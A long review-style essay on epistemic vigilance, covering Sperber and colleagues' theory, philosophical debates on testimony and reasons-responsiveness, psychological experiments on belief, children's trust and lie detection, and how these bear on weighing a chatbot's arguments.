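# Epistemic vigilance and the arguments of AI systems

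## What epistemic vigilance is, and what counts as responding to reasons

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to decide how much to believe what others tell them. They judge whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, compare what she says with what they already believe, and weigh any arguments she offers. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) draws on philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the social sciences to set out a theory of these mechanisms. The theory was meant for people talking to people, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce arguments too, and researchers have applied the idea to them. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) treats vigilance as one influence on how much people rely on a model's advice, and cites earlier work by Ghafouri and colleagues for the finding that fluent answers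 often weaken it.

Suppose a man wants to knock down the wall between his kitchen and his living room, but believes that it holds up the floor above. He describes the house to a chatbot, which answers that the wall almost certainly carries no load, since the joists run parallel to it and no wall upstairs stands on top of it. He follows each step and cannot find a mistake. He still believes that the wall holds up the floor, and he leaves it alone.

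He may be properly vigilant. The chatbot has only his description of the house, he isn't a builder, and an argument can look good to a layman and still be wrong. Or he may have stopped responding to reasons, having made up his mind so firmly that no argument from a chatbot could have changed it. His behavior fits both descriptions. Working out which is true, and what evidence could show it, requires an account of what vigilance is for, which comes from psychology, and an account of what it is to respond to reasons, which comes mostly from the philosophy of free will.

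### Why communication needs vigilance

Sperber and colleagues start from a difference between what speakers and listeners want. A listener makes the effort to understand because he expects true and relevant information. A speaker makes the effort to communicate because she wants the listener to believe or do something, so the message that serves her best is the one most likely to produce that effect, whether or not it is true. Often this does no harm. Parents teaching their children gain nothing by misleading them, and when a truth and a falsehood would work equally well, telling the truth is usually easier. But people also talk to sellers, rivals and strangers, whose interests only partly overlap with theirs.

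Honest error is a smaller danger to a listener than dishonesty. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than he is, and they know things he does not. He might therefore do well to rely on their competence, even blindly, but this reasoning does not extend to their honesty.

Deception could make communication break down. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gains 1 from believing a true message and loses 3 from believing a false one. If he believes everything, he breaks even when a quarter of the messages are false (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). If more than a quarter are false, he would do better not to listen. Now suppose he rejects half of the false messages, while also rejecting one in ten of the true ones. With a quarter of messages false, he gains an average of 0.3 per message (0.9 × 0.75 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 3), whereas a listener who rejects everything gains nothing. Rejecting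 false messages also affects speakers, because they benefit from lying in fewer situations when lies fail more often.

The evolutionary argument follows from this. Human communication is everywhere, and it would hardly have remained so unless it benefited both speakers and listeners on average. Listeners must therefore be able to calibrate their trust well enough to keep communication beneficial, and the authors conclude that the abilities to communicate and to be vigilant evolved together. They infer that a mechanism for vigilance exists because communication has survived, but this doesn't show how well the mechanism works. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has objected that people are too poor at spotting falsehood for vigilance to keep communication beneficial. The authors themselves call several of their assumptions rather speculative. The argument also concerns human speakers over a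 very long time, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that the same mechanisms calibrate trust in a language model well.

Vigilance in this sense is the opposite only of blind trust, so it leaves room for a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people pass very close to one another and anyone might bump into anyone else, by accident or on purpose. People can still stroll along because each of them keeps track of where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. Blanket distrust, which means rejecting what a source says whether or not it is sound, would be like staying indoors.

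The comparison also supports an argument against the view that people trust by default and examine a message only when something prompts them to. They could not notice the prompt unless they were already watching for it. "Epistemic Vigilance" suggests instead that every message may start two processes at once. One works out what the message would mean for the listener if it were trustworthy, and the other assesses whether it is.

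### Understanding without accepting

A speaker wants her listener to understand her and to think or act accordingly, and she can achieve the first without the second. Vigilance operates in this gap between comprehension and acceptance. The gap may be unique to humans. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly raised false alarms, but they may simply be treating its calls as noise, rather than understanding them and declining to believe them.

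Donald Davidson held that we must interpret other people so as to maximise agreement with them, which would make believing a speaker part of understanding her. Sperber and colleagues answer with an example. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner, and Andy protests that champagne is expensive. "Joan has money," says Barbara. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. If he were looking for agreement, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, which is true of almost everyone and does not answer his objection. Instead, he takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that reading would be worth his attention if he believed it. He may still doubt it. Understanding Barbara requires him to adopt what Sperber and colleagues call a stance of trust, but the stance is tentative and does not commit him to accepting her claim.

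A woman who says that she has a seashell in her pocket wants her listener to believe it because she has said so. If she argues from p and q to r, she wants him to believe r because of p and q, and not, as the philosopher Paul Grice noticed, because he trusts her. The man with the wall heard an argument, so his refusal looks worse than if he had merely declined to take the chatbot's word. But few arguments require no trust at all. He knows which way his joists run because he has looked, but he has only the chatbot's word that a wall running parallel to the joists is unlikely to carry them.

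### Three mechanisms

Source monitoring is judging whether a speaker is competent (has true information) and benevolent (intends to share it). Memory researchers use the same phrase for recalling where one learned something. The judgment of a speaker ought to vary with the topic and the occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, one can trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging case by case takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. It is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything, but a listener can still ask who gains if he believes it. Judgments of one source can also affect judgments of another. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* describes "deferred trust", in which people who have come to see other humans as biased or unreliable turn to language models, which seem to them more competent or more neutral.

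Coherence checking is testing a claim against background beliefs. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe. According to the theory, people use only the beliefs that understanding the claim has already brought to mind, so the check takes little effort but is imperfect. For example, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so the two claims conflict. You will revise either your confidence in Lucy or your belief about Gil's profession, whichever you hold less firmly.

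Argumentative reasoning is producing arguments to convince vigilant listeners and evaluating the arguments of others. Suppose Andy remarks that Steve does not seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks that he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept this, and combined with what he knows about why people make such trips, it makes her conclusion easier to believe. Barbara has used Andy's own coherence checking to get past his doubt. In Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's account, reasoning is mainly for exchanging arguments in this way, and solitary thinking is an extension of that use.

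### Must trust be earned?

Philosophers have long asked how much a listener must check before believing a speaker. John Locke thought that holding other people's opinions adds nothing to our knowledge, even when those opinions happen to be true. His modern successors are the reductionists, among them Elizabeth Fricker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think her testimony reliable and no undefeated reason to doubt it. The positive reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony, so justification by testimony "reduces" to perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists don't require positive reasons. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition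 to believe what they hear. More recently, Tyler Burge has argued that we may accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to.

Each side can point to cases that the other has trouble explaining. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check her parents' record, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet both seem justified in believing what they are told. Reductionists who ask for proof that testimony in general is reliable also face a circle, because checking Alice means relying on Bill, checking Bill means relying on Carly, and sooner or later someone has to rely on Alice again. Fricker avoids the circle by asking only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and she exempts small children. The worry about anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey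 imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but he has no reason to believe it either, and it would be odd to say that he may believe it.

The dispute conflates what people do with what they are entitled to do. Sperber and colleagues think Reid's followers are wrong about what people do. In their view, a message triggers the listener's vigilance, and he accepts the message only if that vigilance turns up no reason for doubt. The two camps are closer on entitlement than they look, since some anti-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require the listener to watch for reasons to doubt, which is close to requiring vigilance.

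A reductionist would ask the man with the wall how accurate the chatbot has been on matters he could check for himself. Reid based default trust on a human disposition to tell the truth, so anyone who wants to extend that trust to a language model has to find another basis for it. Even a generous default only permits the man to believe the chatbot. He has not obviously done anything wrong if he doesn't believe it, though this leaves open whether he has failed to respond to a reason.

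### Receptivity and reactivity

The standard account of responding to reasons comes from a theory of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that a person can be responsible for an action even if she could not have done otherwise. Her responsibility depends on the process in her that actually produced the action, which they call the mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one such mechanism, and a hypnotist's suggestion would be another. For her to be responsible, the mechanism must be her own and responsive to reasons.

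Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to turn those reasons into choices and conduct. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) illustrates the requirements with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million and the same mechanism had been at work, you would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, which shows some receptivity. But if you would not have recognised this at $6 million, the $5 million case would be weak evidence that you are receptive enough. The theory therefore requires that the cases in which you would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise form an understandable pattern, and that some of the reasons be moral ones. Reactivity requires only one possible case in which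 you recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise for that reason.

This combination is called "moderate" responsiveness, and it is meant to avoid two bad results. If responsibility required people to act on every sufficient reason, everyone who knowingly did wrong would escape blame. If it required only that at least one reason would move them, someone with a quite insane pattern of sensitivity to reasons would count as responsible. The low bar for reactivity depends on the claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any, which many commentators have rejected.

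Receptivity and reactivity can fail separately. A father's receptivity fails if he hears his daughter's wrong notes at the piano, her teacher's hints and the news of her third failed examination, but never sees any of them as evidence about her talent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Matilda is waltzing when she hears that her mother has had a serious accident. She says she really ought to stop and help, but she keeps waltzing, so she recognises the reason without reacting to it. She would react to some reasons, since she would stop for $1,000 or more, so the theory still holds her responsible.

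The man's case concerns a belief, and people can't believe something at will the way they can raise an arm. McHugh argues in *Attitudinal Control* that people still have a kind of control over their beliefs, which they exercise whenever they revise a belief directly for reasons. For beliefs, receptivity is the capacity to recognise evidence for or against what one believes, and reactivity is the capacity to change the belief accordingly. Bribes no longer count as reasons, because an offer of a thousand dollars can give someone a reason to stop dancing but not a reason to think that a wall carries no load.

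Both capacities concern what a person would do if the reasons were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her behaviour in those other cases matters as evidence that what she actually did was a response to reasons. We can therefore learn little from one refusal about whether the man is responsive to reasons. We would also need to know whether the architect's drawings or a visit from an engineer would have changed his mind, and whether a much better argument from the chatbot would have moved him any more than this one did.

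A person's pattern of recognising reasons can have gaps. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who sees that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but cannot see this about yours. If his pattern still counts as understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If it does not, he is not responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. They conclude that the theory must at least require the person to be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. A listener who weighs arguments from neighbours, newspapers and strangers but never counts anything from a machine as a reason seems a little like Tony. But a machine's argument may differ from a neighbour's in ways that affect how far to trust it, whereas your pain does not differ from Jessica's in any way that matters.

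### First-order and higher-order reasons

A first-order reason bears directly on whether a claim is true or an act is right, while a higher-order reason bears on how far to trust a source, an argument or one's own judgment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* details the usual illustration, in which a pilot named Aisha reads her gauges and maps, does the calculation, and concludes that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She is right about what the readings support. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. The gauge readings are first-order evidence about the fuel, while the altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether she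 should trust her reasoning and not on how much fuel is in the tank.

Many philosophers say that Aisha should become less confident that she has enough fuel, because it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific relying on that calculation. But she must then set aside evidence that is still in plain view and does support her conclusion, and doing this would lead a perfect reasoner away from the truth. Others say that she should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably does not support that confidence. Sophie Horowitz has replied that a pilot who reasoned like this on flight after flight could count her own conclusions as successes and decide that the altitude had never affected her, which is absurd. A third group says that Aisha should dismiss the warning altogether.

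For the man with the wall, the direction of the joists is a first-order reason. The facts that he is not a builder and that the chatbot had only his description to go on are higher-order reasons, and they would apply equally if the chatbot had told him that the wall was holding up the house. If higher-order reasons have no bearing on what he should believe about the wall, he has no reason to doubt an argument in which he can find no fault. If they do have a bearing, he can respond to them or fail to, as with other reasons. For instance, he might learn that engineers had checked the chatbot's answers on forty houses like his and found them all correct, and he could respond by trusting it more or fail to do so.

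## The invented-word experiments: checking a claim against what one already believes

Vigilance, as Sperber and colleagues describe it, requires that people can understand a claim without believing it. Three experiments in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) seemed to show that they cannot. Gilbert and colleagues designed the experiments to settle an old disagreement between René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim without judging it, and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

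Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library that holds mostly nonfiction and a few novels. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes a newly arrived novel look the same as nonfiction. Both systems sort the books equally well if the librarian has time to finish, so the way to find out which one she uses is to interrupt her and then ask about the new book.

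### Hopi words, smiling men and glarks

In the first experiment, 35 students thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. Each read 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor" or "A Monishna is a star", but the Hopi words were made up. The word "true" or "false" appeared after most statements. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

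The interruption barely changed how often students identified true statements correctly (58%, up from 55%), but for false statements, correct answers fell from 55% to 35%. Interrupted students called false statements true more often (33%, up from 21%), but did not call true statements false more often (17%, down from 22%). The Spinozan account predicts this pattern. However, the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it explains only 12 of the 20 points lost. Most of the other eight seem to come from students pressing a "no information" button, which expresses doubt rather than belief.

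The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Students watched video clips of smiling men and learned, either before or after each clip, whether the man was really happy. Interruption cut correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35% but did not reduce correct answers about true ones. Students who knew in advance that a smile was false did no better than those who found out afterwards. If that held generally, vigilance would be limited, because knowing that a speaker was lying would not stop a listener from believing him at first. But the result rests on 18 students, each of whom saw only four faces with an interruption.

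In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged statements about it. They correctly rejected 83% of false statements, but only 76% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. Their accuracy did not drop in this way when they had judged a false statement the first time instead of just reading it.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, then looked at how such mistakes affect people's decisions. Participants read two crime reports in which red type marked false statements. These made the crime sound worse in one report and excused it in the other. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Participants without this task recommended an average of 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 when they excused it.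 Participants with the task recommended nearly twice as many years in the first case as in the second, where the average was 5.83.

Gilbert and his co-authors concluded that people at first believe whatever they understand, and that disbelief takes extra effort, which a busy person may not manage. They thought this natural because people also believe what they see before they check it, and someone who hears "There's a charging rhinoceros!" needs to react as if he had seen it. If they are right, vigilance can only correct beliefs that the listener has already formed.

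### Claims that matter and claims that people know about

Participants in the Hopi experiment had little reason to spend effort on the word "false" because, as Sperber and colleagues point out, nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, by contrast, suggests a good deal about Patrick. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran experiments much like Gilbert's using statements of this kind and did not find automatic acceptance. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives a likely reason. People who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative, rather than storing the original sentence with a "false" tag. People who learn that a Monishna is not a star have no such alternative to remember.

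Gilbert and colleagues also chose invented words so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge and the labels alone would determine what they thought true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, instead used statements that participants could check against what they already knew. They first had 12 students rate 288 real statements. The students judged some, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible", confidently and almost unanimously, but split evenly on others, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Toothpaste contains sulfur". Another 36 students then studied 96 of the statements with their correct labels, and a tone interrupted half of the trials.

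Interruptions again lowered accuracy on false statements about unfamiliar matters, from 55% to 45%. On false statements about familiar matters, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, a drop that came close to statistical significance but did not reach it. Students had at most 2.4 seconds to answer in the final test, which left little time to check the statements against their knowledge then. When the experimenters shortened the limit to 1.4 seconds, accuracy held up best for familiar statements that the students had already studied, which suggests that they had done some of the checking when they first read them.

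A further experiment, similar to the classic Stroop task, offers more direct evidence. In the Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, because they cannot help reading it. Richter and colleagues showed 32 students short sentences one word at a time and asked only whether a particular word was spelled correctly, so the truth of the sentence was irrelevant. Yet when the last word was spelled correctly, students took an average of 744 milliseconds to say so if the sentence was true and 893 if it was false. With faster presentation, students were also slower to answer "no" than "yes" when a sentence was true. Differences in how closely the words were associated did not explain the results.

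The experiment shows that people can notice very quickly, and without trying, that a sentence conflicts with what they believe. It doesn't show that they can detect falsehood itself, because the false sentences were ones that practically everyone in the rating study had confidently called false. Someone who firmly believed that soft soap was edible would presumably have had the same trouble with a true sentence saying that it isn't.

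### What remains of default belief

Richter and colleagues say that Gilbert's account still holds where people have little relevant knowledge, as when a layman reads that "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" is false. Later work has raised doubts about the account even in such cases.

In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) repeated the crime-report experiment in French. In one version, 74 students heard a man and a woman take turns reading reports, and knew that everything one of the two said was false. Half the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir*. The false statements swayed both groups about equally, and both mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. Counting verbs made students' memory worse in general, but did not make them especially likely to believe the false statements. A second version, closer to the original, gave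 much the same result, but its distracted students got only 18% of the digit trials right, so they may not have been paying much attention to the digit task.

If people automatically believed what they understood and could undo that belief with effort, the students who had no other task should have undone it. Pantazi and colleagues think the mistake happens later, in memory, when people remember a statement but forget the label that came with it. Someone could then reject a claim on hearing it and come to believe it afterwards. The bias largely disappeared when the statements came one at a time in a list rather than as part of a story, perhaps because this made it easier to remember each one with its label.

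Plausibility also affects which mistakes people make. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) reran the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, participants mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse. When the claims were implausible, they more often mistook true claims for false ones, which should not happen if people first accept every claim as true. Guessing may also have distorted the early results. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder separated memory from guessing, as the Psychonomic Society describes, and found that distraction impaired memory for "true" labels as well as "false" ones. With nonsense statements, it impaired memory only for "true" labels. These results contradict Spinoza's model, but they don't fit Descartes's very well either.

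Spinoza's view that understanding a claim always brings belief in it still has defenders, mostly among philosophers. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that people use information they accept while distracted as a premise in their reasoning, just as they use beliefs. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of the psychological evidence, disagrees with Spinoza and describes processes by which people spontaneously reject false information. Spinoza's view now looks too strong. The evidence better supports a tendency to accept plausible claims about which one knows little, which is compatible with the account given by Sperber and colleagues. They add that such a tendency would not be irrational, since most of what people tell one another is presumably honest.

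### From conflict to decision

The Stroop-like delays show that people register a conflict, but not what they do about it. To explain that, we have mainly the theory of coherence checking, which Sperber and colleagues build on their account of how people understand one another. In the earlier example, Lucy tells you that Gil, whom you believe to be a doctor, is 22. To work out why she is telling you this, you look for something that follows from it, which brings to mind some of your beliefs about Gil and about doctors, including how long medical training takes. You find the conflict without setting out to test Lucy, because one of the inferences you draw to see her point contradicts your belief that Gil is a doctor.

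When a claim conflicts with what you believe, your response depends on how much you trust the speaker and how firmly you hold your belief. If a drunken stranger claims to have seen a white elephant in the next street, you dismiss it. If you had taken Gil to be in his early twenties and he tells you that he is 29, you correct your belief, because he knows his own age and you were going by his looks. It is harder when you trust the speaker and are also confident in your own belief. Suppose instead that Gil seems to be in his early twenties, and Lucy, whom you trust, says that he must be in his early thirties. You have to give up either your estimate or some of your confidence in her, and this usually takes conscious thought about how good your own grounds are.

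Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that restores coherence. You could reconcile Gil's age with his profession by deciding that medical training is short, but you are too sure that it is long, so you will give up something else.

The man who was told by a chatbot that his kitchen wall carries no load has noticed a conflict of this kind. He could have resolved it by giving up his belief about the wall, but he chose to trust the chatbot's answer less. Whether that was sensible depends on where his belief came from. He has good reason to keep it if a builder who had worked on the house told him that the wall held up the floor, and much less reason if he assumed so because the wall is thick. The conflict would feel the same to him in both cases, and he can tell from it that there is a mistake but not whether it is his or the chatbot's.

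### What the check cannot catch

The check uses only the beliefs that come to mind. Suppose the man once saw a steel beam resting on that wall while a plumber had the floorboards up. If the chatbot's talk of joists does not remind him of the beam, he will find no conflict, even though he knows something that should make him doubt the answer. Speakers can influence what comes to mind by choosing what to mention, and this can help a listener see that a claim is true or keep him from noticing that it is false.

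Distrusting a source may make people think of contrary ideas without deciding to, which would give them more to check its claims against. In an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) that Richter and colleagues describe, participants saw a face that they had learned to associate with true or false messages. They then saw a word, followed a tenth of a second later by another word, which they had to classify as an adjective or a noun. One would expect a word of similar meaning to help most after a trustworthy face, but after an untrustworthy face, an opposite helped more, as "hollow" did before "full".

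The other limit is ignorance. A listener who knows nothing about toothpaste has no belief for "Toothpaste contains sulfur" to contradict. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, applies this to chatbots, arguing that users can check an answer only against what they already know. Mistaken beliefs can make them reject a sound answer or accept an unsound one. Kubsch adds that chatbots' fluent, confident prose makes their answers seem trustworthy whether or not they are, so a user may notice a conflict and not act on it. The argument is theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how readily people act on such conflicts when an AI is confidently wrong.

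When a chatbot gives false evidence on a subject that is new to the user, the user may find nothing wrong by checking it against what they already believe. They can still ask whether the chatbot is trustworthy, although research on lie detection suggests that people are bad at judging this from how someone looks and behaves.

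## Children choosing informants and adults judging liars: checking the speaker

A listener who knows too little to judge a claim can still ask whether the speaker knows the subject and means to tell the truth. Developmental psychologists have studied how children learn to do this, and social psychologists have studied how well adults detect lies. Their results look hard to reconcile, because preschool children choose their informants quite sensibly while adults detect lies only slightly better than chance.

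### Which puppet to believe

Children have to take a lot on trust. As Pasquini and colleagues (2007) point out, nobody learns about germs or the shape of the Earth from their own experience. But even very young children notice some errors. At 16 months they react when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they think are false.

*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) tested whether children trust a speaker less after hearing that speaker misname things. Three- and four-year-olds met one person who named things correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Both people then offered names for objects the children had never seen before. Children who could consistently say which person had been reliable trusted that person's names for the new objects.

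*The ontogenesis of trust* (Clément, Koenig and Harris, 2004) reports two experiments with puppets. One puppet always gave the right answer and the other gave strange ones. Most four-year-olds expected each puppet to keep answering as it had before, and believed the accurate one. However, they ignored even the accurate puppet when it contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective.

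These experiments concern competence. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) examines benevolence, in three studies of children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind puppet over a mean one. In the second, children heard that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe him anyway, but children aged four and over worked out that the opposite of what he said was true. In the third, children heard only that the puppet was mean and did not want them to find a sweet, so they had to work out for themselves that he would mislead them about where it was. They began to manage this at about four and kept improving over the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that preferring a kind speaker, understanding that a lie is false and understanding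 that a liar means to deceive are separate abilities.

Children under four can keep trusting an informant despite repeated evidence that she is misleading them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls while a woman pointed to the empty one. The children had heard that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they guessed wrong, and after each of ten rounds they saw where it had been. Three-year-olds still did not learn to choose the other bowl. This trust seems to be specific to being told something. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal and colleagues, 2010), an experimenter either told three-year-olds the wrong place to look for a sticker or put an arrow there. All the children went to the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look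 in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement continued to believe it.

Mascaro and Morin doubt that three-year-olds are incapable of distrust. Children of that age reject a confident speaker who contradicts what they can see. When Mascaro told them that a statement about a hidden object was "not true", they worked out where the object really was, although many later misremembered the speaker as having pointed to the right place. Mascaro and Morin suggest instead that young children expect people to tell the truth. This expectation is reasonable for children who get most of their information from their parents, and it weakens at about the age when they begin to spend more time with other children, whose interests often conflict with their own. The explanation fits this timing but remains a conjecture.

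### Fifty-four per cent

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from their truths without training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

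A listener's impression that someone is lying is therefore very weak evidence that they are. The judges identified 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of truths for lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, a listener as accurate as these judges would be right only about 12% of the time when they thought someone was lying (0.1 × 0.47 / (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39)). Picking statements at random would find a lie 10% of the time.

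Bond and DePaulo do not regard the ability as trivial. Judges differ so little in accuracy that an advantage of four percentage points over chance is fairly large relative to the variation among them, and by that measure it is slightly larger than the typical effect in social psychology. This shows that the advantage is real, but it gives a listener little help in deciding whether to believe a particular speaker.

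People probably judge liars badly because liars hardly behave differently from anyone else. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, compared this explanation with the idea that people look for the wrong signs. They found that people's judgments mostly follow the right signs, but that these signs are only very weakly related to lying. What people say about liars is less accurate. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, but the psychologist Aldert Vrij reviewed 46 studies of gaze and found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers in five of them and less in six, with no difference in the other 35. Telling a lie need not change how someone behaves, and an honest person may fidget because she is afraid that nobody will believe her. Liars do tend to differ in vocal pitch, and lies tend to be shorter and less plausible than true statements.

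Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks that the 54% comes from a few very bad liars. A class could average 55 out of 100 on a true-or-false test for different reasons. Each student may have learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest, or ten questions may have been so easy that everyone got them right and the other ninety so hard that everyone had to guess. Levine argues that lie detection is like the second case. Neither training nor police experience makes people much better at detecting lies, and people differ more in how honest they seem than in how well they judge honesty. If he is right, a listener will catch the occasional very bad liar but do little better than guess with the rest.

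### Michaelian's objection

Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), uses these findings against the evolutionary argument for vigilance, which holds that communication could not have lasted unless listeners could protect themselves against liars. He separates two claims that the argument conflates: that listeners look out for deception (bare vigilance), and that they also often catch it (effective vigilance). The argument needs effective vigilance, since watching for liars does not protect a listener who never recognises one.

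Michaelian thinks most of the evidence Sperber and colleagues offer supports only bare vigilance. For example, they cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces they saw for a tenth of a second. The ratings correlated strongly (0.73) with those people gave without a time limit. People evidently judge trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment doesn't show whether they judge it accurately, and there is reason to doubt that they do, since they tend to trust people with baby faces. Michaelian makes a similar complaint about the research on children. The experimenters either told the children which puppet was mean or let them see which one made mistakes, so children who distrusted that puppet may still be unable to recognise a liar without such help.

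Michaelian also distinguishes three degrees of effectiveness. Vigilance is strongly effective if it is the main reason listeners usually avoid being deceived, moderately effective if it and some other factor both contribute significantly, and weakly effective if listeners are vigilant and usually avoid deception, but mainly for some other reason. He defends the weak version, arguing that listeners usually avoid deception mainly because speakers are mostly honest. American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day. On his account, people believe what they hear by default and become suspicious only when something strikes them as odd, such as sudden extreme nervousness. He thinks their suspicions are then usually accurate but too rare to filter out many lies.

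Michaelian thinks that believing by default is a good policy when lies are rare, and the earlier example supports him. In that example, a listener gains 1 from believing a true message and loses 3 from believing a false one. If a tenth of messages are false, a listener who believes everything gains an average of 0.6 per message. A listener who sorts messages as well as Bond and DePaulo's judges gains only 0.39, because he rejects so many true ones. Such sorting would not help much if lies became common, either. Believing everything no longer yields an average gain once a quarter of messages are false, and sorting no longer does at about 28%.

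Michaelian argues that speakers are honest because lying has disadvantages for them. People stop listening to someone they know has lied. Biologists give a similar explanation for some animal signals, which take little effort to produce but are reliable because cheats are penalized. Lying is also emotionally hard for anyone brought up to think it wrong. Michaelian puts the most weight on mental effort. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent while suppressing the truth, and to watch both her own behaviour and her listener's reactions.

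Michaelian admits there is limited direct evidence that lies are rare, so he also argues that there can't be many, because people can hardly detect lies and yet communication has not collapsed. But the lie-detection experiments mainly measured how well people judge strangers on the spot. If listeners have other ways of protecting themselves, communication might survive much more dishonesty than he allows.

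### Motives, track records and reputation

Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that it is hard to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour. They thought it more important to find out how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Dan Sperber's reply to Michaelian, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. A low rate of lying would then not be evidence against vigilance, since vigilance would be helping to keep the rate low.

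The two sides disagree partly about what to count as vigilance. When Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour. They had heard the truth from a third party, found physical evidence or received a confession. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies afterwards, but he calls this ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves the word "vigilance" for detection on the spot. This seems too narrow. Someone who discovers a colleague's lie a day later, and then doubts what she says, is protecting himself from being misinformed again. Four-year-olds do much the same when they stop believing an inaccurate puppet. If this counts as vigilance, so does much of what Michaelian describes as the social consequences of lying, because liars suffer them only if listeners remember and react. Guilt and mental effort are different, since they would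 restrain a speaker even if her listeners believed everything. How much each of these deterrents contributes to honesty is an open question. A test in which strangers watch a video and give a verdict can't answer it, because the test ends before a liar's reputation could suffer.

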